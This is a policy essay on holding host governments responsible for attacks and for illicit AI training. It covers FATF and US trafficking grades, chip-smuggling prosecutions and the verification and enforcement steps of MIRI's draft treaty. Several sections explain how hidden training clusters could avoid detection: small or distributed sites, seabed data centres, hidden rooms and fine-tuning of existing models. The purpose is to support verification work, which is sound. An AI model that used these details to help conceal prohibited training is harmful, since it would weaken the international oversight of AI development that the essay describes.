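The hardest cases concern armed attacks by private groups that no state controls. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The group was based in Afghanistan, most of which the Taliban governed. Few people claimed that the Taliban had ordered the attack, but the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda for years, despite a 1999 Security Council demand to hand over its leader, Osama bin Laden.

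The day after the attacks, the Council condemned them in a resolution that also affirmed the right of self-defence. The Taliban refused an American ultimatum to surrender al-Qaeda's leaders, and on 7 October the United States and Britain began bombing both al-Qaeda and Taliban targets. Many governments supported the bombing or did not object to it.

Yannakogeorgos reads the episode as a precedent for treating a group as the de facto agent of a state that harbours it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the tests for attribution, under which harbouring a group is not enough. Schmitt and Watts offer a better explanation. In their view, al-Qaeda did not act for any state, but the United States could still defend itself against the group because the Charter's article on self-defence does not require the attacker to be a state.

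Their explanation fits the strikes on al-Qaeda's camps better than the overthrow of the Taliban, which went beyond stopping the group that had attacked. The case was also unusual because the attack was enormous, the Security Council had already imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and only three states recognised them as Afghanistan's government. A case against a state hosting a ransomware gang would share almost none of these features.

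The ICJ has been less receptive than the Security Council was to claims of self-defence against non-state attacks. In a 2004 advisory opinion, it described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. In *Armed Activities*, it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo, but it left open whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could ever justify self-defence. Schmitt and Watts think the court ignored what states had accepted after September 2001.

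Those who accept self-defence against private groups still have to justify fighting on another state's territory. Their usual answer is that a victim may do so if the host is unable or unwilling to stop the attacks. Ashley Deeks, an American legal scholar, proposed tests in a 2012 article to make that judgement less arbitrary. She would require the victim to:

- seek the host's consent or cooperation before using force alone;
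- ask the host to deal with the threat and give it enough time to respond;
- make a reasonable assessment of the host's control and capacity in the area;
- make a reasonable assessment of how the host proposes to stop the group;
- consider how the host has behaved in earlier dealings.

Deeks allows the victim state to skip the request if asking would probably warn the group. That exception is understandable, but it applies most easily to governments the victim already distrusts, and an outside check would be most valuable in those cases.

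Because she prefers consent, she treats weak and unwilling hosts differently. In 2014 the Islamic State group held territory in both Iraq and Syria. Iraq could not defeat it alone but asked for help, so American aircraft could attack it there with Iraqi consent. Syria had not consented to American action, and the United States told the Security Council that the Syrian government could not and would not confront the group's safe havens effectively. A government on rung 2 that invites help can set conditions for it, but one that refuses may lose any say in what happens next.

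The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Turkey are among the states that have endorsed the doctrine. Syria objected to its use in 2014, and Mexico and Brazil have since criticised it as an expansion of the Charter's exceptions. Many governments have said nothing, which may mean agreement, indifference or a wish not to quarrel with the United States. Support is too concentrated among militarily powerful states and their allies to show that the doctrine is settled law, though it is better evidence of how those states will respond when an armed group attacks them.

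Supporters also limit the doctrine. Schmitt and Watts would require the victim state to warn the host state first, if feasible, and to do no more than is necessary to end the attack. On this view, the doctrine could never justify bombing a country for failing to arrest thieves.

### Force before an attack

Governments also disagree about whether a state may use force before an armed attack. The Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some states read those words literally. Others rely on a formula from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that left "no moment for deliberation".

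Britain and the United States accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They have argued that imminence depends on more than timing, and that a terrorist group's known plans or a last chance to stop it may also make an attack imminent. Critics answer that such a flexible standard lets a government attack based on its own prediction.

The case for striking even earlier, against a capability that might become dangerous years later, is much weaker. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it argued that the reactor would eventually produce weapons to use against Israel. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Some proposals for limiting AI would allow such protective actions against prohibited projects. These actions would raise the same objection unless the host state had consented in advance.

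### The ten rungs and the available responses

The table applies these rules to Healey's scale. It omits retorsion because it is lawful on every rung, and necessity because it is available on any rung in a true emergency. The third column lists responses that governments have used or writers have proposed, but for which the rung alone does not provide a settled legal basis.

| Rung | Lawful if the response meets the conditions above | Used or proposed, but disputed or unlawful |
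|---|---|---|
| 1 Prohibited | Aid and joint policing | Entering the host's networks without asking |
| 2 Prohibited but inadequate | Aid, training and joint operations by consent | Force because the host is "unable" |
| 3 Ignored | Countermeasures against the failure to act | Force because the host is "unwilling" |
| 4 Encouraged | As on rung 3; against the attack only if the state adopts it | Treating praise as proof of authorship |
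| 5 Shaped | As on rung 3, and against any unlawful support | Treating the supplier of tools as the attacker |
| 6 Coordinated | As on rung 5; against the attack if the state's control was sufficient | Answering the attack on evidence of a suggested target |
| 7 Ordered | Countermeasures against the attack; self-defence if it is an armed attack | Force against attacks below that threshold |
| 8 Rogue-conducted | Countermeasures if the unit acted officially; self-defence only if force is still necessary | Striking the leadership after it has stopped the unit |
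| 9–10 Executed, integrated | As on rung 7 | Armed reprisals after the danger has passed |

The entry for rung 2 applies to a government that is trying to stop the attacks or operations. A government that is able to stop them but unwilling can face the same countermeasures as on rung 3.

The lawful responses at rungs 6 and 7 often differ more than the evidence does. A leaked message that reads like a suggestion may justify pressure on the host over its support, while one that reads like an order could justify a response to the whole attack. A cautious victim will choose a response that would be lawful even if the message was only a suggestion.

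### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

A government must decide case by case whether to use most of these responses. In some standing systems, such as the one in financial regulation, consequences follow directly from a published grade.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. A country with poor enough results normally gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF agrees on an action plan with its government and places it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The most serious cases go on a separate "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to business with these three countries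 and to impose financial restrictions on North Korea and Iran.

To leave the grey list, a government must complete its action plan. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the reforms are working and that political support for them will last, and the members decide whether to remove the country at one of their three annual meetings. The government therefore has to show sustained effort, which it cannot do with isolated arrests or promises.

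The FATF does not ask for sanctions on grey-listed countries, but banks and investors still react. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For a $30 billion economy, that would be about $2.3 billion.

The main difficulty is that countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that deter investors. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which economic and political factors to control for, but no such method can adjust for causes missing from the data. An earlier study of international bank payments by Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. The two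 figures measure different things, so neither can be used to check the size of the other, but both suggest that a listing harms a country financially.

A grade also covers only what the assessors examine. Cambodia was on the grey list from February 2019 to February 2023 and left it while scam compounds were operating in the country. It had improved its financial rules enough to complete its plan, but the plan did not cover how police treated people held in the compounds. Politics limits the black list too. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but its members have not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

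In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus more on richer countries and large financial sectors. It will normally review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and it will give those it reviews two years to improve. In effect, the FATF admitted that the earlier system fell too heavily on poor countries whose failings did little harm abroad.

### The American trafficking tiers

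The United States runs a similar system on its own, under which the State Department has graded governments' efforts against human trafficking since 2001. Tier 1 governments meet a set of minimum standards in American law. Tier 2 governments do not meet them but are making significant efforts to do so. The department puts those at risk of falling to Tier 3 on a watch list. Tier 3 governments are not making such efforts and may lose some kinds of American aid, though the president can waive the penalty.

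Yannakogeorgos proposed copying this model for cyber attacks. His standards include prosecuting hackers, keeping a contact available at all hours for foreign investigators, updating extradition law and punishing officials who take part in attacks. Outsiders can check most of these. But he wanted the US Department of Defense to gather the evidence, and few rivals would trust grades from another country's military. According to figures he reproduces from the security company Symantec, the United States was itself the largest source of network attacks in 2011, with 21.1 per cent.

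There is good evidence that politics affects the trafficking grades. In 2015 Reuters reported that the State Department's trafficking experts had disagreed with its regional diplomats over 17 countries and had prevailed on only three. Malaysia rose from Tier 3 to the watch list that year. Congress had just restricted fast-track approval of trade deals with Tier 3 countries, and Malaysia was negotiating a large trade agreement with the United States. The State Department denied that trade had influenced the decision. Whatever the reason for Malaysia's grade, attaching a penalty to a rung gives diplomats who object to the penalty a motive to dispute which countries belong on that rung.

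FATF members can also trade favours, but many governments take part in each decision and the assessments are public. A cyber scale with consequences would need at least that much separation between the people who examine the evidence and those who manage relations with the country concerned.

### Objections to holding governments liable

Healey's approach puts pressure on the host state, which is best placed to stop an attack. A victim may spend months tracing a gang that the local police could visit in an afternoon. The host has little reason to send them if it faces no consequences for inaction.

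One objection is that this punishes weakness. A country with a handful of trained investigators will fail more often than one with thousands, and the grey list shows that markets can penalise it before anyone assesses how hard it tried. The limits on due diligence protect poor countries from lawful countermeasures, but not from retorsion or banks' caution. Yannakogeorgos's rule of offering aid first is a better safeguard, provided the offer is genuine and does not require the host to open its networks to foreign intelligence services. The FATF's longer deadlines for the poorest countries would also be easy to copy.

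Liability also gives governments a reason not to investigate their networks, since they may find attacks that they then have to stop, and can plead ignorance if they never look. For the gravest cyber attacks, Finlay and Payne suggest keeping strict attribution for a forcible response, but holding the host state liable for non-forcible remedies even if the attackers had merely used its territory. The state could then no longer use ignorance as a defence, but it could discharge its liability by helping the victim.

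Their proposal goes too far, because attackers choose whose computers to hijack and so could choose which government is held liable. Finlay and Payne reply that mistakes matter less when the response involves no force, but suspending a trade agreement can still put thousands of people out of work in a country that did nothing. A detailed warning from the victim removes the excuse of ignorance and does much less harm. Warnings don't help with attacks that nobody has noticed, but for those a duty to maintain a basic reporting centre would be more useful than liability for every hijacked machine.

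Critics also fear that governments will answer countermeasures with more countermeasures. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* adds that states that become skilled at self-help may lose interest in sharing intelligence or building joint institutions. They would also acquire rule-breaking tools that remain available after the dispute ends.

Finlay and Payne point to the opposite danger, that victims will retaliate in secret if the law requires proof they can never obtain. Nobody could then test their evidence or hold them to proportionality. Both fears are predictions with little data behind them, but the danger of secret retaliation is still a good reason to keep some open response available on rung 3.

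A victim state can reduce the risk of escalation by privately giving the host state a deadline, starting with a measure that can be reversed, and stating what would end it. This works best if the host can comply without admitting guilt. For example, a government that would never admit to protecting a gang may still agree to seize a server.

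## Signs of state involvement in illicit AI training

After a ransomware attack on a hospital, investigators can examine the hospital's computers, and the victim's government can soon send the host state a server address. Illicit AI training has no victim to supply that evidence. It does no visible harm while it runs, and most of its data traffic never leaves the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes the remaining traffic as modest and intermittent, and says an operator can disguise it.

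A training site is in some ways easier to find than a gang's servers. The gang can switch servers overnight, but a thousand chips need the same building, power supply and cooling for weeks. The chips come from a few manufacturers, which keep sales records. Much of the other evidence is in records held by the host country's electricity company, customs service and planning office. The host government is therefore usually better placed than foreigners to find the site.

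Late discovery is a serious problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, so someone could carry one out on a disk. Evidence that emerges a year after training could still show who was responsible, but other states could not be sure that every copy of the model had been deleted.

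### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft of November 2025 shows what a limit might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose four main limits on computing:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and an international technical body may monitor them.
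- No one may put more than 10²³ FLOP into further training of a model that already exists.
- Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity must be in a declared, monitored facility.

The ban would start slightly below the scale of recent leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the draft's 16-chip rule, a hidden cluster is itself a violation, so an outsider who finds one does not have to prove that it was used for illegal training. That would be hard to prove, because chips training a new model look much the same from outside as chips running an old one.

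Governments that join the agreement would have to inventory their clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and halt and report any prohibited run they discovered. These duties would make ignorance a weaker excuse than it is for cyber attacks, where governments have no general duty to monitor networks. A party that never looked for clusters would already be in breach. The duties would not apply to states outside the agreement.

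### How long a run takes and how much power it needs

The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 of them perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years.

Each chip draws 700 watts, and servers and network equipment add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows about 1.5 kilowatts. The table uses both figures and assumes utilisation stays the same at every size.

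| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power draw | Comparable site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100–150 MW | Heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10–15 MW | Large data centre or factory |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1–1.5 MW | Hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 10 months | 100–150 kW | Shipping container with air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | 16–24 kW | A few server cabinets |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training would take 11.7 days with 1,000 chips and two years with 16. These times are shorter than those in the table because Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that the chip processes twice as fast. A competent operator might therefore need less than half the time in the table.

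The limit on further training is much easier to break. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 chips would exceed 10²³ FLOP in a month, and 16 chips would do so in six months. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. Someone who started from one of these would need only a small site.

Electricity is a minor cost compared with chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses roughly 0.7 to 1 million kilowatt-hours at any of these sizes, which would cost $70,000 to $105,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price in the draft, which is about $500,000 for 16. An official who offers cheap electricity therefore helps such a project less than an official who speeds up its grid connection or lets the chips through customs.

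### What officials would know at each scale

A government could know that a building exists, that it contains AI chips, or that the chips are training a banned model. The building's size is good evidence that the government knows it exists, but weak evidence that the government knows about the banned training.

Someone in the national electricity system has to plan for the load from 100,000 chips. Senior officials could still believe they had approved an ordinary data centre or a smelter, but a single inspection would reveal the mistake. If they are warned and refuse to send inspectors, it becomes hard to dispute that rung 3 applies.

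The utility would notice the power demand of 10,000 chips but might not find it odd. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures for 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The cooling equipment is more distinctive, because the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

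A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket. The local utility and a building inspector may know about it, but there is little reason to presume that a minister does. At 100 chips or fewer, a site's size gives no reason to presume that any official knows about it, so investigators need direct evidence, such as a warning sent to a named office.

### Reading the host country's records

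Administrative records can show which officials dealt with a site and what they learned. The links below to Healey's rungs follow from his definitions, but nobody has tested them.

An approved grid connection application shows that the utility knew how much power the site would draw, but if the utility is private, it doesn't show that the government knew. If the utility reported an unexplained constant load and the energy ministry did nothing, that supports rung 3. If an official who knew the site's purpose ordered it connected ahead of other customers, that supports rung 5.

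False customs papers suggest that the importer was deceiving the host government, which fits rung 1 or 2. Accurate papers for thousands of chips missing from the international register suggest that officials knew about them and failed to act. If customs officers let the crates through on a ministry's instructions, the government was helping. The draft would require governments to give 14 days' notice of transfers, so a lawful import would also leave a record abroad.

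**Land and building permits.** A permit for a warehouse with its own substation should prompt questions. A local inspector who visited and approved it may have been careless or bribed. A national decree exempting that one address from inspection is much harder to explain innocently. A site on a military base suggests rung 8 or above, unless the base just leases land to businesses.

Tax records may show that a company has $31 million of equipment and no customers. This is unusual, but a new company may look like that for a year. Tax relief is evidence of state support for an illegal training run if officials granted it to the company specifically after learning its purpose, but not if it is available to technology firms generally. Tax records may also reveal the real owner when a front company signed the lease.

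**Policing.** Police might visit the site, speak to a manager at the gate and leave, as Cambodian police did at scam compounds. That fits rung 3 if their superiors knew and accepted it. A police warning to the operators before an inspection fits rung 5 if it reflects policy. If police arrest an engineer who reported the site, that suggests at least deliberate protection.

**Specialists.** Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers secretly. Ordinary work visas are weak evidence of state involvement. If a defence laboratory assigned staff to the training run and still pays them, that suggests rung 7 or above.

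This last kind of evidence is weaker for small projects, which can copy published methods and mainly need technicians. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day run by Meta on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per chip, a thousand-chip cluster would have about 14 interruptions in 29 days, which a small crew could handle.

The next table gives a sign for each rung and an explanation that would weaken it.

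| Rung | Sign at an illicit training site | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Prohibited | Police cut the power, secure the chips and report the run | Officials moved the main cluster elsewhere first |
| 2 Inadequate | Officials ask for foreign help because they have no chip register | They have refused for years to create one |
| 3 Ignored | The ministry receives the address and sends nobody | The warning never reached anyone with authority |
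| 4 Encouraged | Ministers praise companies that defy the limit | They mean a lawful project |
| 5 Shaped | Officials supply land, chips or warnings of inspections | They thought the site was an ordinary data centre |
| 6 Coordinated | A ministry suggests how several companies should divide the training | It was coordinating permitted research |
| 7 Ordered | A state contract specifies the model and the delivery date | The company exceeded a lawful contract |
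| 8 Rogue-conducted | A military laboratory hides the run from its own leaders | The leaders arranged to be able to deny it |
| 9 Executed | The run is on an approved government budget | The budget covered a different, permitted run |
| 10 Integrated | Company and military engineers share chips under one manager | They rent space in the same building |

### A state front or a protected private project

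Suppose inspectors learn of 2,000 chips in a provincial warehouse that belongs to an unknown private company. Local police have twice turned visitors away. The company may be a front for a ministry, which would put the project on rung 7 or higher. Or it may be a private venture that pays the police chief, in which case the national government could be on rung 2 or 3, or know nothing about the project.

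Whom a company deceives can help show whether a state is behind it. A private venture with only local protection has to hide from the national tax office and customs service as well as from foreigners. A state front can give its own government accurate accounts and lie only to outsiders. But a secretive ministry may also hide the operation from other ministries, so false tax returns do not rule out a front.

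A police chief can keep visitors out of a warehouse, but he cannot normally clear $60 million of chips through a national port or exempt the site from a national register. If several national agencies make exceptions in the same month, that suggests the involvement of someone with authority over all of them. If protection ends when the police chief loses his job, he probably arranged it on his own.

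Investigators should also examine who funded the training and who receives the model. A venture with private investors will want to sell or use the model. State investment alone proves little, but a company that received state money, has no plan to earn it back and delivers the model to an intelligence service looks much more like a state contractor.

A state can also become responsible for a private training run it did not start. If a government discovers the run and lets it finish in exchange for a copy of the model, it breaches the draft's duty to halt the run. Continuing the run for its own benefit could also amount to adopting it, as Iran adopted the occupation of the American embassy. The date the government discovered the run therefore matters as much as who started it.

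A front company may work for a state other than the one where it is based. For example, a company in one country could train a model for another country's army, and investigators would then have to assess each government's degree of responsibility separately.

### How well outsiders could find undeclared sites

Advanced AI chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten use data on 20.2 million of these chips from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

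Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was hiding them, and far fewer below that size. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from one program that sorts satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If operators hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

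Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about searches that have the host government's help. Under their timetable, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth day and 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters would take until the second year. Nobody has tried to meet these planning targets. If governments adopted them, though, a country that still had an unregistered 10,000-chip site after three months would have to explain why its officials had not registered it.

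Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings, partly because one training run can be split across several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adds that suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could reveal hidden sites, and that inspectors should check declared data centres for hidden rooms. A hidden room would make electricity records weaker evidence, because the utility would already have a lawful explanation for the site's power use.

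In their September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but constant hands-on repairs would be extremely difficult. Only a well-resourced state could accept the cost and delay, and it would do so only for concealment. Satellites would probably not detect the heat of a running site, and underwater microphones would have to be fairly close to it. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction and maintenance, because few shipyards can build the pressure vessels and perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables. They consider disguised industrial buildings and underground sites more likely choices.

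A seabed cluster of that size would itself be strong evidence of a high degree of state responsibility, since a private company would have little reason to pay for it. This inference does not extend to small clusters, because a rich company might manage a single underwater capsule without a government's help. The study's design assumes two megawatts per capsule, enough for a thousand chips, which need at most about 1.5 megawatts.

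### What the chip-smuggling cases show

The closest real evidence comes from American prosecutions for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. These cases concern export law rather than illegal training, and most of what follows is alleged, not proven.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion of servers on the men's instructions and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The FBI said the defendants forged documents and set up fake equipment to pass audits. The executive, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty.

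On 1 October 2026, officers arrested the owner of a California server business. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly sent $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. One order was for 27 H100 servers, priced at about $7.6 million in total. If each held eight chips, as is common, the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy roughly 14,500 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days, so smugglers can evidently move enough hardware for a prohibited training run.

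The total number of H100s already smuggled into China is much less certain. Scher and colleagues put it at between 100,000 and a million, but cite no source.

The cases provide little evidence of what the transit governments knew. American rules did not require a licence to ship the servers to Malaysia or Singapore, so the imports could have looked lawful there. The reports describe no warning that either government ignored and no official who helped, so these shipments do not place either government on Healey's scale. Now that the charges have publicised the route, how the two governments handle similar cargo will be better evidence.

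China's role is also unclear. In a November 2025 case, prosecutors described a front company called Janford Realtor and payments wired from China. In *Federal authities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia reports that Chinese authorities had allegedly told companies to stop using foreign chips, which would be evidence against official encouragement. He also claims that the smuggling had effectively ended, but gives no evidence for this. A buyer's location in China does not establish state involvement, and American export law does not oblige Beijing to stop Chinese companies from buying the chips.

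The United States is the host state in these cases, since the smugglers allegedly worked from its territory. The prosecutions put it on rung 1 or 2. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department revealed one operation, Gatekeeper, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. These actions are compatible, because a government can prosecute past offences while relaxing the rule for future sales. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has since said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with some exceptions.

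Investigators also tend to learn of smuggling late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips through mobile networks, reports that they reconstructed these diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. By then a prohibited training run could be over, since a thousand chips could finish one in a month. A host government whose inspectors approved a site may also have been deceived with bogus equipment like that used in the Super Micro case.

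### How cheaper training weakens the evidence

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft uses a factor of 3.

If a model needs 1,000 H100s for 29 days now, then at the slowest of those rates, about 110 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after two years, and about 12 could after four. At the fastest rate, 17 would be enough after one year. Within one to four years, a site that now needs roughly as much power as a hospital would shrink to a few cabinets, and better chips would shrink it further.

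The effect on responsibility depends on whether the limit changes. If it stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller run is no longer banned outright. But every run in this example still exceeds 10²² FLOP and would need advance approval, and those on more than 16 chips would also need a declared site. The host government could therefore still have to answer for an unapproved run. If the technical body lowers the limit to keep up, the run remains banned outright. Either way, officials could now easily overlook the site of a secret run. The draft would restrict AI research partly to slow the fall in the amount of compute that training needs.

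Training across many small sites would cause a similar problem. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so splitting them up does not make the run legal. But each site would look like a minor customer locally, and if the sites were in different countries, no single government might have enough information to recognise the run. The operator who connected the sites would know, and so would any ministry that gave the orders. To show that a host government knew, investigators would need a message, a payment or a warning that reached its officials, because the size of the local site would be almost no evidence of what they knew.

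## How a host government's rung should shape the response to illicit AI training

A government that finds a banned training run abroad must decide whom to ask for help, how long to wait, and what to do if nobody stops the run. MIRI's draft agreement sets out steps for this, but they depend little on the host government's rung.

### The steps in MIRI's draft

Under Article I of the draft, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures to prevent it in countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that an unfinished model would become that, so under Article II the parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of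 the training limits is aiming for superintelligence.

A party that suspects a secret training run can raise its concern with the host under Article XI. The host must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and give clarification within five days. Article X provides for challenge inspections, which require the host to open the suspected site within 24 hours. The draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve each inspection. If these steps fail, the parties can turn to sanctions and then to the protective actions in Article XII, up to and including military force.

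Article XII applies to "a State or other actor", whether or not the state has joined the agreement. The actor could be a company that has deceived its own government. Action therefore does not depend on the host's rung, and foreign forces could disable a training site even if the host government knew nothing about the training run.

A host that has joined the treaty accepted this risk in advance. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it, so parties that used force in a non-member country would need another legal basis. The obvious one is self-defence, but it is a weak basis for using force against a model that might become dangerous later.

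The draft's deadlines are long compared with a training run, though short by diplomatic standards. A thousand H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days at ordinary efficiency, or about 12 days at the higher speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Step | Time allowed | Share of the run completed meanwhile, slower speed | Faster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | 5% | 13% |
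| Host gives a clarification | 5 days | 17% | 43% |
| Host then admits inspectors | 24 hours more | 21% in total | 51% in total |

These totals leave out the time the council needs to agree on an inspection. With 10,000 chips, the run takes three days or less and could finish before the clarification is due. The limit on further training of an existing model is ten times lower, so even 1,000 chips would exceed it in about three days. A government should therefore request an inspection on the day it raises its concern, because it will often be too late if it waits for each step to fail before starting the next. Sanctions usually take months to have an effect, so they will rarely stop the current run, though they can discourage another.

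### A government that tries and fails

Read literally, Article I puts a government in breach whenever someone develops superintelligence on its territory, however hard the police tried to prevent it. Together with Article II's presumption, it could also put the government in breach for any unauthorised training run above the limits. Article V is stricter still. Under it, each party "ensures" that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is in a declared facility, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of smaller stocks of chips. The drafters evidently chose not to limit the duty for larger clusters to one of effort.

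International courts have interpreted similar wording less strictly. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ treated a duty to prevent as a duty to use the means reasonably available. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered states' duty to "ensure" that mining companies they sponsor follow the rules. It held that a state must do its best to secure compliance but need not guarantee it.

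Other parts of the draft also fit the gentler reading. Article IV forbids governments to "permit" prohibited runs, which suggests that a government is in breach only if it had some choice. It also requires a government that discovers such a run to report and halt it. If every discovery proved a breach, governments would have a strong reason not to report what they found.

A diligent government would therefore have a good defence, but the drafters should write this into the text rather than leave it to a court. They could solve most of the problem by making prevention a duty of effort, while keeping strict duties to report a training run, halt it and admit inspectors. Even a weak government can report what it has found and let inspectors in.

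Winning this argument would not protect the building, because Article XII would still cover the company inside it as an "other actor". Whether the host has broken the agreement affects what it owes, but other states may want to stop the training run either way.

### Fault or danger

One possible rule is to scale the response to the host government's fault. A government that helps stop an illicit training run would receive thanks and technical assistance, one that ignores the run would face pressure, and one that ordered it would face the harshest measures. Countermeasures already work roughly like this. The rule gives governments a reason to cooperate and protects those that a private company has deceived. Without that protection, weak countries would have less reason to join an agreement.

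Scaling the response to the host government's fault is a flawed approach because illicit AI training proceeds just as fast whoever is to blame. If the host sincerely wants to stop the training but can't, such a response might consist of a course for its police, and the model would be finished before the course began.

The rival rule scales the response to the danger and the time left. The main argument for it is Barnett's. A finished model can run on a few chips, so governments that failed to stop its training might have to monitor every small cluster, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Governments therefore have the best chance of preventing the harm before training finishes, when no one can yet be sure how serious it would be.

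The danger rule has two weaknesses. If a government that helps faces the same response as one that obstructs, it has less reason to help. Danger is also hard to measure and, judging by the draft's own numbers, will often be lower than Article II presumes. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous with current methods. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much compute. With 2025 methods, a run that just reaches the limit would use up some of the safety margin without creating a new kind of threat.

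A run of the same size could become much more dangerous if research continued. Even at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve five years from now what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Anyone assessing the danger therefore has to consider the operators' methods and any existing model they started from, as well as the amount of computing.

A combination of the two rules works better than either. It is the author's synthesis and does not come from the draft or from any government's policy:

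- The danger and the time left decide how fast other states act and whether they must stop the run.
- The host's rung decides whom they ask to stop it, what help they offer and who pays afterwards.

Two examples show how this differs from the simple rules. Suppose a government orders its own laboratory to carry out a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP without approval. A thousand chips would finish in 14 hours, and the model would probably be harmless. The government's fault is serious, so other parties should demand an explanation and closer monitoring at its expense, but they have no reason to send aircraft. Now suppose a company with much better training methods than those of 2025 has hidden 10,000 chips in a province that a well-meaning government does not control. Other states would have to act within a day or two. They should do so with the host's consent and at their own cost.

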